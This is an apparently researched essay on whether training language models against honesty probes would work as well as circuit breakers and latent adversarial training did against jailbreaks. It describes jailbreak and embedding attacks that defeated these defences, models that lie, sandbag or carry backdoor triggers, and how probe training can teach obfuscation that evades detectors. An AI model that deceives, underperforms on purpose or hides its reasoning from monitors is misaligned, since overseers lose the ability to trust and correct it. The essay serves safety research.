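# Does training against honesty probes inherit the success of circuit breakers?

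## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

Circuit breakers are a method for stopping language models from producing harmful text. In most safety training, raters mark a model's answers as good or bad, and training makes the good ones more likely. Circuit breakers instead act on the model's internal state, the numbers it computes while producing text. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The paper's main version, representation rerouting (RR), trains the model until its internal state on harmful text no longer resembles the state it had before this training, so that a harmful answer breaks off.

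Zou and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers might also mitigate "harms like power-seeking or dishonesty", and that this "can be as simple as adjusting the circuit breaker set". The circuit breaker set is the collection of examples on which training changes the model's internal state, while a separate retain set holds examples on which the state should stay the same. Adapting the method to dishonesty would therefore mean replacing the weapon recipes in the circuit breaker set with lies. They made this suggestion in passing and did not test it. Andy Zou, the first author, also uses honesty and jailbreak robustness as the two examples of a single approach in his talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*.

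If training on internal states made models harder to jailbreak, perhaps training a model against a dishonesty detector would make it honest. Such a detector estimates from the internal state whether the model is lying, and training would push its score down. This inference goes further beyond the precedent than the original remark did. The content changes from harmful text to dishonesty, and the method changes too, because RR doesn't use a detector. Zou and colleagues did build detectors of harmful content, but only as monitors. When one flagged a token, generation stopped and a refusal replaced the answer. They call this "representation reading" and distinguish it from RR, which they call "representation control".

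Here, a lie is an assertion that the speaker believes is false. Deception is broader and includes any attempt to cause a false belief, even by making true statements.

### The rule against training on detectors

Many people who work on AI safety think developers should never train against this kind of detector. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) makes the argument in item 27 of *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect that attempts to align advanced AI will fail. He writes that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours more aligned thoughts and partly favours "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect".

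The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the rule its popular name. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), he describes an AI that produces an output X by some method M, and people who use a technique T to learn what the AI is doing. He says developers may train on X but must never train on M or T, because T is how they find out that the model is misbehaving. He was responding to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), and to OpenAI's advice against strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. He had already used the phrase, with a question mark, in the heading of a section on jailbreaks in his newsletter *AI #68* (June 2024). His wording covers every interpretability technique, but the case he discusses is written reasoning, and internal states may respond differently to training.

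A little arithmetic shows what the rule claims. Let d be the share of a model's answers that are deceptive. A detector's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of deceptive answers it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest answers it flags by mistake. The share of all answers that it flags is then

d × TPR + (1 − d) × FPR.

Suppose the model deceives in half of its answers, and the detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. The detector then flags half of all answers. Suppose training lowers that share to 20%. Perhaps the model now deceives in only one answer in eight and the detector works as well as before. Or the model may deceive as often as before, while the TPR has fallen to 30%. The flagged share is 20% in both cases, so nobody can tell them apart using only the number that training was lowering. The second case is a failure called obfuscation, in which a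 detector's score falls without a matching fall in the behaviour it was meant to detect. Yudkowsky's "partially" doesn't specify how the training pressure divides between reducing deception and making it harder to detect, and the division could well differ between training methods.

The rule came into dispute early in 2026. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, had published an essay on "intentional design", its term for using such tools to work out what a model would learn from a given piece of data, then intervening in training to change what the model learns. Critics objected that the company might help the leading developers train on model internals. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, answered them in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He argues that all training puts pressure on some stand-in for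 the behaviour developers want, and that he knows of no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals.

Nanda also suggests a benefit of the technique, which is that some properties may be much easier to specify from a model's internals than from its text, such as whether it did something for the right reasons or behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Honesty is one such property, because a rater who marks an answer wrong cannot tell from the words alone whether the model lied or was mistaken, and a rater who does not know the truth may reward the lie. The risk is losing the detector as a check on the finished model, which is why some people want to keep detectors out of training altogether. Nanda does not expect the leading developers to adopt the technique soon, since their training systems are delicate and hard to change. One commenter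 on his post disagrees and estimates that the simplest version would take a few days of work.

### Activations, probes and training

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. These vectors are the model's activations, also called internal representations or hidden states. Each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer below using the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

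A probe is a small classifier that estimates some property from the activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, places such classifiers under concept-based interpretability, which starts from a high-level concept and looks for it in what the model has learned. The simplest kind is linear. Write h for the activation vector at one layer and one token. The probe has a vector of its own, w, of the same length, and a single number b, and it computes

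score = w · h + b.

The dot product w · h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it measures how far h extends in the direction of w. A sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), then maps the score s to a number between 0 and 1, which can serve as an estimated probability. To build a probe for lying, researchers collect activations from honest and dishonest text, label them, and choose the w and b that best separate the two groups. This does not change the model's weights. A score meant to show whether the model is lying or deceiving is called an honesty signal.

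In a toy model whose activations have only two entries, a linear probe might have w = (1, 0) and b = −1. An activation of (2, 1) then gets a score of 1, which the sigmoid turns into 0.73, and an activation of (0, 1) gets −1, which becomes 0.27. The second entry doesn't affect the score, whatever it encodes. In a real model, h has thousands of entries, but a linear probe still responds to only one direction in that space. Probes can also be small neural networks, which respond to more complicated patterns. Zou and colleagues tried both kinds in their monitors.

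Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the training loss, a measure of how badly the model is doing on the current examples. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. The training algorithm uses it to nudge all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several answers, some procedure gives each a reward, and the update makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. Any procedure that returns a number can assign the reward.

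### How a model's internals can enter training

Nanda's post distinguishes several kinds of "training on interpretability", which people in the debate often treat as one thing. They differ in how much information about the detector reaches the weights.

The most direct method is to add a probe's score to the loss and let gradients pass through the probe. The loss becomes the ordinary task loss plus λ · σ(s), where s = w · h + b and λ sets how much the probe's score counts. The gradient of the added term with respect to the activation h is λ · σ(s) · (1 − σ(s)) · w. This is a scaled copy of w, so in every update the term pushes the activations in the direction opposite to w, which lowers the probe's score. Nanda describes this as a strong signal on how to break the detector. His definition covers any function of the internals, so it also includes RR, although RR's loss compares activations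 with those of the original model and contains no probe.

A probe's score can instead go into the reward in RL. The model writes an answer, the probe scores the activations behind it, and a high score lowers the reward. No gradient passes through the probe, so the update receives one number for the whole answer and no information about which direction in activation space would have improved that number. The update still changes the weights, and therefore the activations that the probe scores next time. Nanda finds this less worrying than passing gradients through the probe, though he thinks it could still break a probe. A commenter under his post guesses that RL is worse, because gradients through a particular probe would defeat only that probe, while RL would teach the model habits that get past many probes. Nanda replies that nobody knows and that someone should run the experiment.

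The same exchange compares honesty probes to reward models, the networks that score answers for RL. Many reward models are in effect a linear probe on the last layer of a language model, and developers have long used them with no apparent serious harm to interpretability. That record may not carry over to honesty probes, because a reward model is usually a separate network that stays fixed while the main model trains. Training therefore cannot change the activations that produce the reward model's score, but it can change the activations an honesty probe reads, since those belong to the main model.

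Developers can also alter the activations during training without changing the loss. Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activations, so that h becomes h + αv, with α setting the strength. Ablation removes a direction. If v has length 1, h becomes h − (v · h)v, which has no component along v. These alterations don't add a score for training to lower, but they change what the model can draw on as it learns the task, and so what it learns. Nanda is more hopeful about this use because gradient descent tends to take the path of least resistance. If the model has another good way to do the task, the intervention only has to be harder to get around than that alternative is to learn. Latent adversarial training (LAT), the other jailbreak defence that people cite as a precedent, also alters activations during training, but it picks alterations that make the model behave badly and trains the model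 to behave well despite them.

The most indirect use of a detector is to label training data. A developer might run a probe over a model's answers, throw out those it flags, and train on the rest. A commenter on researcher Steven Byrnes's post *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) suggests a variant in which, whenever a detector catches the model lying during RL, the developer trains it on text that encourages honesty. The detector's score then enters neither the loss nor the reward.

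That does not remove the pressure. Mowshowitz quotes a joke by the researcher known as Davidad in which Frog puts a model's chain of thought in a box that blocks gradients, and Toad points out that there is still selection pressure. If a developer discards every lie that a probe flags, only the lies it missed remain in the training data. Mowshowitz therefore counts any use of a monitor's findings that affects a model as optimisation against the monitor. By that strict standard, every use of a detector described here breaks the rule, though probably not to the same degree. A filter applied once to a data set exerts far less pressure than a gradient that points along w at every step.

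### Frozen and refreshed probes

Training changes the activations the probe was fitted to, so researchers have to decide whether to update the probe. They can use a frozen probe, which keeps the same w and b throughout, or a refreshed probe, which they refit to the changing model during training, for example every 100 steps.

If the model still lies but its activations when lying have shifted away from w, a frozen probe gives those lies low scores, whereas a refitted probe can find the new direction and keep penalising them. Nanda thinks refreshing the probe would probably make the training more effective, but it worries him more than using a frozen one. Training against a frozen probe puts pressure on one particular direction, so researchers can probably still fit a working probe to the finished model. Repeatedly refitting the probe puts pressure on "the property of being probeable", which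 is likely to produce a model whose representations no probe can easily read.

One reader found a gap in this argument. The reader pointed out that training against a probe can end in three ways: the model becomes honest without shifting its representations, it shifts them but a new probe can still detect dishonesty, or it shifts them so far that no refitted probe works. The reader asked why the second outcome in one round should make the third more likely in the next, since a model that shifted its representations linearly once might do so again. Nanda replied that the pressure accumulates over the rounds. Neither offered data, and Nanda's post lists as an open question whether a new probe would work on the finished model even if the probe used in training was frozen.

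Another proposal, from a commenter on Byrnes's post, is to recompute the probe continually and pass gradients through its construction too. Shifting the representation would then not evade the probe, because the probe would shift with it. The commenter concedes that a model could still evade it by encoding the difference between truth and lies in a way that no linear probe can express. With any design, researchers can also keep a held-out probe and use its scores only to check the result, not for training.

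### Two questions for the comparison

The comparison depends on whether the representation that training changes is the thing that needs to change or only a measurement of it. RR targets the activations on harmful text directly, on the working assumption that the model needs something like them to write the harmful answer, so disrupting them disrupts the answer. With an honesty probe, developers care about whether the model deceives people. The probe's score is evidence of that, so lowering the score helps only as long as it stays good evidence.

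According to Byrnes, a detector stays reliable when used this way if the training signal it produces does not also reshape the representations it depends on. By a detector he means any system that takes in activations and outputs a number, whether a linear probe or a team of researchers who study each state for a week and rate it from 0 to 10. He believes that the human brain largely meets this condition. A person's belief that a friend is suffering can trigger an innate reaction that changes what the person wants without directly rewriting the belief, because beliefs and desires sit in different parts of the brain and learn in different ways. A language model has no such partition, and Byrnes fully accepts the forbidden-technique argument for straightforward training of language models.

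The other question is whether deception could continue in features that no probe reads. In the toy model above, training can lower the probe's estimate from 0.73 to 0.27 by changing only the first entry of the activation. This stops the deception if it depended entirely on that entry. But if the second entry, or some combination of the two, can serve the same function, the model deceives as before despite the lower score. A model with thousands of entries per vector and dozens of layers has many possible substitutes, though this does not show that training would find them. The two questions can also have different answers. Even if a score is only a measurement, it could be safe to train on if no other features could support deception. Byrnes allows for this exception but calls it a long shot.

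## How do rerouting and latent adversarial training work, and how well did they hold up?

During training, rerouting (RR) computes its loss from the model's activations, while latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs those activations and computes its loss from the model's output. Neither method uses a probe. Both appeared in the summer of 2024 with strong results against jailbreaks, but later tests found weaker protection than those results suggested.

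### Representation rerouting step by step

To build the circuit breaker set, Zou and colleagues prompted an uncensored language model to write short harmful requests in many categories, along with answers that comply. They dropped any example whose wording overlapped heavily with HarmBench, the benchmark of harmful requests they later used to test the trained models. The retain set holds ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public collection, and prompts from XSTest, a data set for catching models that refuse too readily. For Llama-3-8B, which had already been trained to refuse harmful requests, they added examples of refusals to this set.

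Training uses two versions of the model. The original stays frozen as a reference, and the other has small trainable LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. Each adapter adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, so the layer uses W + BA. Only B and A change during training. The adapters are in every linear layer from layer 0 to layer 20, and the loss compares activations at layers 10 and 20.

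In each training step, both versions process a batch of text from the circuit breaker set. The rerouting loss is

ReLU(cos(h_orig, h_new)),

where h_orig is the original model's activation and h_new is the trained model's activation on the same text. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero.

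Suppose activations had only two entries and the original model's activation on some harmful token were (3, 4). Before training, the new model has the same activation, so the loss is 1. An activation of (4, 3) still gives a loss of 0.96, while (4, −3) is orthogonal to the original and gives 0. An activation of (−3, −4) has a cosine of −1 with the original, which ReLU turns into 0, so moving past a right angle doesn't lower the loss any further.

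This loss does not specify where the new activation should go. Each activation vector in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 entries, so the directions orthogonal to h_orig fill a 4,095-dimensional space, and any of them brings the loss to zero. Zou and colleagues also tried moving the activations towards random vectors. On Llama-3-8B, one version of this worked but left average attack success at 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss, and two other versions failed to train.

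The same training step also processes a batch from the retain set, where the loss is the L2 distance between the two activations:

‖h_orig − h_new‖₂.

This is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries, so it penalises any change in direction or length. The total loss is a weighted sum of the two parts. At step t of T, the rerouting loss has weight α(1 − t/2T) and the retain loss has weight αt/2T. Only the rerouting loss counts at the start, and by the last step both have weight α/2. For Llama-3-8B, α was 10 and T was 150, so the weights were 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through. Training took 20 minutes on a single GPU.

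For Llama-3-8B, the researchers kept harmful answers in the circuit breaker set but removed the requests that had led to them. RR can only disrupt a state that the training text produces. If the text opens with a harmful request, it may trigger the model's refusal training, and the activations over the answer may then differ from those the model would have while writing such an answer itself. Without the request, a refusal is less likely to be triggered, and the activations should be closer to those of a model whose refusal a jailbreak has already overcome. In an ablation, the average attack success rate over six attack settings was 5.8% without this change and 2.5% with it.

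The refusals in the retain set are meant to preserve the model's existing refusal behaviour and general ability. Leaving them out cut attack success even further, to 0.6%, but made the model worse at ordinary tasks. Zou and colleagues made neither adjustment for Mistral-7B, which had no refusal training to work around.

### What rerouting achieved in 2024

Zou and colleagues tested the models under ten conditions. One was a plain harmful request, and the other nine were attacks. Some of the attacks manipulate the model's inputs or activations numerically, which an ordinary user cannot do. RR's training included none of these attacks. The researchers used a classifier to label whether the model complied, and checked the labels by hand.

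| | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with RR | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Success of plain harmful requests | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| MT-Bench (conversation quality, out of 10) | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

The models' abilities hardly changed, although Llama-3-8B refused almost three times as many harmless requests as before. These results attracted attention because RR protected models against attacks it had not been trained on. On Mistral-7B, an older defence trained against one particular automated attack did better than RR on that attack, which succeeded 7.8% of the time compared with 11.2% for RR. But another attack succeeded 68.7% of the time against the older defence and 17.5% against RR. The model with the older defence also scored only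 6.00 on MT-Bench.

Zou and colleagues explained this by arguing that the internal representation behind a harmful output does not depend on which attack elicited it. If that is right, a defender only has to cover the harmful outputs, which are easier to list than all the prompts that might lead to them. Their measurements of activations fit this account in the cases they examined. When they wrote the start of a harmful answer for the model, the cosine similarity between the old and new activations dropped sharply from layer 10 onwards, often before the model had generated a word of its own. In other cases the model began the harmful answer and then produced meaningless text.

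The method also worked on AI agents, which act by calling software functions. The researchers wrote 100 requests for harmful actions, such as sending a fraudulent email, and added harmful function calls to the circuit breaker set. Llama-3-8B's compliance fell from 58% to 8% when they made the request directly, and from 82% to 14% when they forced the model to begin its reply with a function call. At the end of this experiment, they remark that RR might mitigate dishonesty. This is an extrapolation, and the agent result supports it only to the extent that lies resemble harmful function calls.

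One of their ablations suggests a limit to such extrapolation. They divided the training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate Llama-3-8B on each, and tested every model on all six. Each model resisted attacks best in the category it had trained on. Broad categories such as "Harmful and Illegal Activities" carried over to others better than narrow ones such as cybercrime, and the researchers concluded that robustness depends largely on how close the training harms are to the tested ones. Mistral-7B's robustness held up fairly well across categories. The Llama-3-8B result still suggests that circuit breakers trained on a set of lies would protect best against the kinds of lie in that set.

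### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training searches for prompts that make a model misbehave, then trains the model to behave well on them. The search is slow because prompts consist of discrete tokens, and it has to try many combinations. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches among the model's activations instead, which are continuous, so gradients can guide the search directly. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues developed targeted LAT, which searches for activations that produce a specific bad behaviour (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, 2024). In earlier, untargeted versions, the search only pushed the model away from the good answer.

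The method treats the model as two functions in sequence. The first, f, turns a prompt x into activations, and the second, g, turns those activations into probabilities for the output. Each training example has a prompt x, a good answer y (for jailbreaks, a refusal) and a bad answer ỹ that complies. LAT adds a perturbation δ to the activations, so the output becomes g(f(x) + δ). The loss L(g(f(x) + δ), y) is high when the model gives the answer y a low probability. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses LAT as a comparison for another defence, writes the whole problem compactly as

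min over θ, max over δ, of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with ‖δ‖₂ < 6.0,

where θ stands for the model's weights.

The inner step, the maximisation, holds the weights fixed and looks for the δ that makes the refusal as unlikely and the harmful answer as likely as possible. It uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves δ a little in the most damaging direction and shrinks it back to the allowed length if it has grown too long. Without this bound, δ could grow large enough to overwrite the prompt, and the model would then learn nothing useful about that prompt. The outer step, the minimisation, holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights so that the model refuses anyway. The next round searches for a new δ against the changed model. In the implementation just quoted, each search takes 16 steps and is followed by four weight updates, and training runs for 500 steps in all.

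Suppose a model refuses a request for a weapon recipe 99% of the time. The inner step might find a perturbation of the model's activations that lowers the refusal rate to 20%. The outer step then trains the model to refuse under that perturbation. Repeating this with many perturbations is meant to make the model resist jailbreak prompts nobody had thought of, on the assumption that real jailbreaks change the activations in similar ways.

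Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the activations at four evenly spaced layers, with a separate bound for each layer, and only at prompt tokens. To preserve ordinary behaviour, they either also trained on harmless conversations or used KL regularisation, which penalises the trained model's output probabilities for moving away from the original model's. All these losses are computed from the model's output, and none includes a score read from the activations that training could lower. Training can reshape the activations in any way that produces the right answers.

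Their main jailbreak experiments combined LAT with refusal training and another form of adversarial training, which perturbs the model's input embeddings (the vectors it first converts each token into). On Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate across six settings was 19.6% for the original model, 6.0% after refusal training alone and 1.8% after the full combination. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. It is unclear how much of the gain came from LAT, because the researchers did not test refusal training and embedding perturbations without LAT on this model. On Llama-2-7B, where they made that comparison, the version with LAT was the most robust on average. It also matched or beat a strong adversarial-training baseline on all but one measure, with less than a seven-hundredth of the computation.

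Sheshadri and colleagues also used LAT to remove backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has trained a model to show only after a secret trigger. They started with five models that gave harmful answers when the prompt contained a particular phrase, and trained them without knowing the phrase. δ stands in for the trigger because it can put the model into a harmful state without the phrase. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. With the trigger present, one backdoored model scored −12.9 before any treatment, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after preference training with LAT. The other four models also improved.

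This result is more relevant to deception than the jailbreak results, because a backdoored model behaves well in every test that lacks the trigger. The researchers suggest that LAT solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models that hide harmful behaviour until some condition is met. Five small models with keyword triggers are limited evidence for such a strong claim, and the training data already described the harmful behaviour in general terms.

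The last set of experiments concerned unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model. Sheshadri and colleagues tested how easily the knowledge came back by retraining the unlearned models repeatedly on just two examples. This closed an average of 74.7% of the gap to the original model for models unlearned without LAT, and 59.9% for those unlearned with it. LAT therefore made the knowledge somewhat harder to restore, but much of it still came back easily. The researchers had hypothesised that LAT removes the internal mechanisms behind unwanted behaviour, and they write that their results support but do not confirm this. They also warn that the method is hard to tune and that they only tested models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

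### How both methods fared in later tests

The first serious challenge to RR came within weeks. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Schwinn and Geisler re-examined an attack from the original evaluation that alters the model's input embeddings. Zou and colleagues had reported that it succeeded 15.7% of the time against Mistral-7B with RR and 9.6% against Llama-3-8B with RR. After a few simple changes to the attack, Schwinn and Geisler reached 100% on both. They checked 20 answers that the automatic judge had counted as successes and 20 that it had counted as failures. They found one mistake among the successes and three among the failures, so the judge had probably not inflated the success rate.

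They had become suspicious because attacks that can change the input without limit nearly always succeed in other fields. The same attack also reached 100% against three models without circuit breakers, so the weakness is not unique to RR. The attack requires the model's weights, so it can't be used against most commercial systems. The result still weakens the original claim, because Zou and colleagues had included embedding attacks as a stand-in for the worst an attacker could do, and the low success rates reflected a weak version of the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a later study of attacks that adapt to the defence they face, also reports 100% success against circuit breakers on HarmBench.

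Zou and colleagues designed and tested RR for single exchanges, so conversations with several turns pose a different problem. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft ran 20 automated multi-turn attacks for each of ten harmful goals. Against Llama-3-8B with RR, 54.2% of the attacks succeeded, only slightly fewer than against the original model. Another language model scored the attacks, but its scores did not always match the researchers' definition of success, so they produced five successful conversations by hand for closer study.

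The researchers then trained probes on the activations to tell the circuit breaker set from the retain set. The probes were more than 99% accurate on single exchanges, but they classed most tokens in the final harmful answers from the five conversations as benign. The same answers, word for word, looked more harmful when the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same thing.

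This weakens Zou and colleagues' explanation for RR's success. If the representation behind a harmful output were independent of the attack, the earlier conversation should not have moved it into the benign region. RR had trained the model to disrupt one family of internal states, and the multi-turn attacks produced the harmful text through another. The gap existed before RR training, since Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the same drift towards the benign region in the original Llama-3-8B. They studied only five conversations closely, but these suggest that the training data left out a route to harmful output that the model already had.

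Many multi-turn attacks use another language model as a judge, which scores each answer so that the attacker can improve the next prompt. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) defend against these attacks by rewriting the model's answers so that the meaning stays the same but the judge's scores mislead the attacker. They report that combining this defence with circuit breakers makes a model more robust than either defence alone.

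LAT has had a similar history, although its critics have mostly been people proposing a rival method. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), for instance, objects that LAT needs more than 150,000 training examples and can badly damage a model's usefulness. In the most detailed recent comparison, *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues trained three models with targeted LAT and tested each on seven attacks. They scored the answers for harmful compliance, with lower scores meaning less of it, and counted refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

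| Model | Average attack score, before and after LAT | Score on a code-based attack, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 → 10.2 | 23.3 → 19.9 | 5.6% → 21.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 → 6.6 | 22.3 → 19.2 | 10.0% → 38.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 → 12.7 | 25.9 → 22.8 | 1.2% → 4.7% |

LAT still lowers the average considerably on all three models. It does little against the attack that disguises requests as programming tasks, and it makes Llama-3-8B refuse more than a third of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests. Chen and colleagues attribute the uneven protection to the inner step, which aims each perturbation at one fixed harmful answer, so the model learns to recover from only a narrow range of failures. Their own method searches for many different perturbations at once and lowers the score for the programming attack to between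 6 and 9.

The over-refusal figure is hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper, in which Llama-3-8B complied with 99.8% of harmless requests after LAT. The two tests used different requests, and Chen and colleagues took theirs from a benchmark designed to provoke needless refusals. They also trained the LAT models themselves, as a baseline for their own method. Sheshadri and colleagues found that LAT's results depend heavily on the data, the layers and the size of the perturbation, so a version tuned by its supporters might do better.

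Both methods make many jailbreaks less likely to work, but neither stops an attacker who adapts to it. Almost all the evidence comes from open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't show how either method would perform on the much larger systems that companies now deploy. The precedent for honesty training is therefore weaker than the 2024 figures suggest. In each of the later failures, though, somebody found an input that the trained model handled badly. Critics of training against probes worry about a different problem, obfuscation, in which training itself teaches the model to get past a detector.

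### Whether rerouting removes the capability

Zou and colleagues describe RR as removing a model's ability to produce harmful outputs. An August 2026 experiment by Le, Tan and Williams-King, in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, suggests that RR leaves the ability in place and blocks access to it. They study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. They fine-tuned models to answer multiple-choice questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. Because the hidden capability is known, researchers can measure how much of it a technique brings back.

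Their technique edits the activations while the model runs. They take the average difference between the activations with and without the password, scale it to length 1 and call it v. The edit replaces an activation h with

h − (v · h)v + t*v,

which ablates v and then steers along it to t*, the value typical of the unlocked model. The edit uses the same v and t* for every question, so it cannot pass on any answers. Applied at a handful of layers, it recovered between 94% and 101% of the lost accuracy in eleven models with up to 32 billion parameters.

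The researchers then applied RR on top of the password lock, so that the model's activations without the password no longer resembled the original ones. The edit that had recovered 99% of the gap on the plain lock now recovered −11%, which means the model did slightly worse than with no edit. Fine-tuning the model to answer correctly, normally the most reliable way to bring back a hidden capability, recovered at most 19%.

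They also tried a more flexible correction, a linear map fitted to turn the locked activations into the unlocked ones. It reproduced the unlocked activations closely, and almost exactly along the direction that controlled the lock, but recovered at most 2% of the gap. Le and colleagues explain that RR acts each time the model processes text, so even if an edit restores the right activations at one layer, the adapters in later layers reroute them again. With the plain lock, later layers don't undo the edit.

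The capability still survived. With the password, the model's accuracy stayed within 0.04 of its level before the treatment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Le and colleagues add that removing the RR adapter brings back the plain lock, but this proves little, because LoRA never changes the underlying weights and removing the adapter restores the earlier model. The accuracy with the password is better evidence, because the adapter was active during that test. But the set-up partly builds in that result, since RR here targeted only the activations without the password.

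The embedding attack by Schwinn and Geisler supports the same conclusion for ordinary circuit-breaker models, which have no password. It drew harmful answers from the rerouted models without changing their weights, so those models must still have been able to produce them. If RR worked on lies as it does on harmful text, the model could probably still deceive but would break off when its activations resembled those in the training set.

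RR's resistance to fixed edits also has limits. Le and colleagues repeated the experiment on a model released by other researchers, which also had RR on top of a password lock. The edit recovered 89% of the gap when they measured only which answer letter the model favoured. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the edit recovered 35% of the gap in coherent answers. This is far below the recovery on plain locks but well above the −11% on their own model. Le and colleagues limit their claim to the fixed interventions they tested and note that attacks tailored to each input do succeed.

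## Is the trained representation the target or only a measurement?

Representation rerouting (RR) changes the internal state from which a model writes harmful text. Adding a probe's score to the training loss as a penalty lowers that score, which correlates with dishonesty, but the dishonesty itself may depend on something else in the activations. This is the main reason to doubt that honesty probes would repeat the success of circuit breakers. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) propose two ways to train against probes. They see an advantage in this training because a probe can reward a good internal process as well as a good answer, but they warn that a monitor may stop being reliable once it becomes a training target, a case of Goodhart's Law.

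### How a probe penalty moves an activation

The gradient of the penalty λσ(s) with respect to the activation h follows from the chain rule. The sigmoid has the derivative

e⁻ˢ / (1 + e⁻ˢ)² = σ(s)(1 − σ(s)).

Raising one entry of h slightly raises s in proportion to the matching entry of w, so the gradient of s is w itself. Multiplying the parts together gives

∇ₕ λσ(w · h + b) = λσ(s)(1 − σ(s)) w.

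The factor in front of w sets only the size of the push, so the penalty pushes along −w whatever the lie is about. In Llama-3-8B, it does not push directly in the other 4,095 dimensions.

The penalty also pushes about a hundred times less hard on the most obvious lies than on borderline cases, because the factor σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) is 0.25 when s = 0 and about 0.0025 when s = 6. A developer can fix this by penalising −log(1 − σ(s)) instead, which has the gradient σ(s)w, but this gradient still points in the direction of w.

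RR compares each activation with the original model's activation on the same token, so the direction it moves away from differs from token to token. It also requires a larger change. If h is orthogonal to h_orig, then by Pythagoras

‖h − h_orig‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖h_orig‖²,

so the new activation must be at least ‖h_orig‖ away from the old one. Lowering a probe's score by k only requires moving a distance of k/‖w‖, which may be a small fraction of the activation's length.

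### A toy example

Suppose activations have two entries, and the activation is (3, 4) on some lie. The probe has weights w = (1, 0) and bias b = 0, so it reads only the first entry and its score is 3. The model's later layers use only the second entry to produce the lie. The developer stops training when the score reaches zero.

The penalty moves the activation to (0, 4). The score is now zero, but the second entry has not changed and the model still lies. If the later layers had used the first entry to produce the lie, the same move would also have removed the lie.

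RR might instead move the activation to (4, −3). This changes both entries and reverses the sign of the second, so it disrupts the lie even if the developer doesn't know which entry the lie depends on.

| | Activation | Probe's score | Second entry | Cosine with (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| After the probe penalty | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 0.8 |
| After rerouting | (4, −3) | 4 | −3 | 0 |
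| After another possible rerouting | (−4, 3) | −4 | 3 | 0 |

The last row shows that RR isn't guaranteed to work either. The activation (−4, 3) also brings the rerouting loss to zero, yet it keeps three quarters of the entry that produces the lie. RR forces a large change somewhere in the activation, so it is likely to change whatever the behaviour depends on.

The example is also unfair to probe penalties in one respect. Training adjusts weights, not activations, and a single weight can affect both entries. Suppose both entries come from one feature in an earlier layer, with strength z, so that h = (pz, qz) for some weights p and q. Two different models could produce the same activation of (3, 4):

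- In model A, z = 1, p = 3 and q = 4.
- In model B, z = 3, p = 1 and q = 4/3.

Suppose training can change both z and p, and let the penalty equal the score, pz, to keep the arithmetic simple. The derivative of pz is z with respect to p, and p with respect to z. In model A, training therefore lowers z three times as fast as p at first. With small steps, z reaches zero while p is still about 2.8. The activation ends at (0, 0), so the penalty has removed the lie. In model B, training lowers p faster, and p reaches zero while z is still about 2.8. The activation ends at about (0, 3.8), and the lie survives almost intact.

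Both models get the same probe score and the same gradient at h. They differ in how their earlier layers produce the activation, which the probe doesn't measure. A penalty on a mere measurement can therefore still remove the behaviour, if the easiest way to lower the measurement is to change what causes it.

### Good detectors can be poor levers

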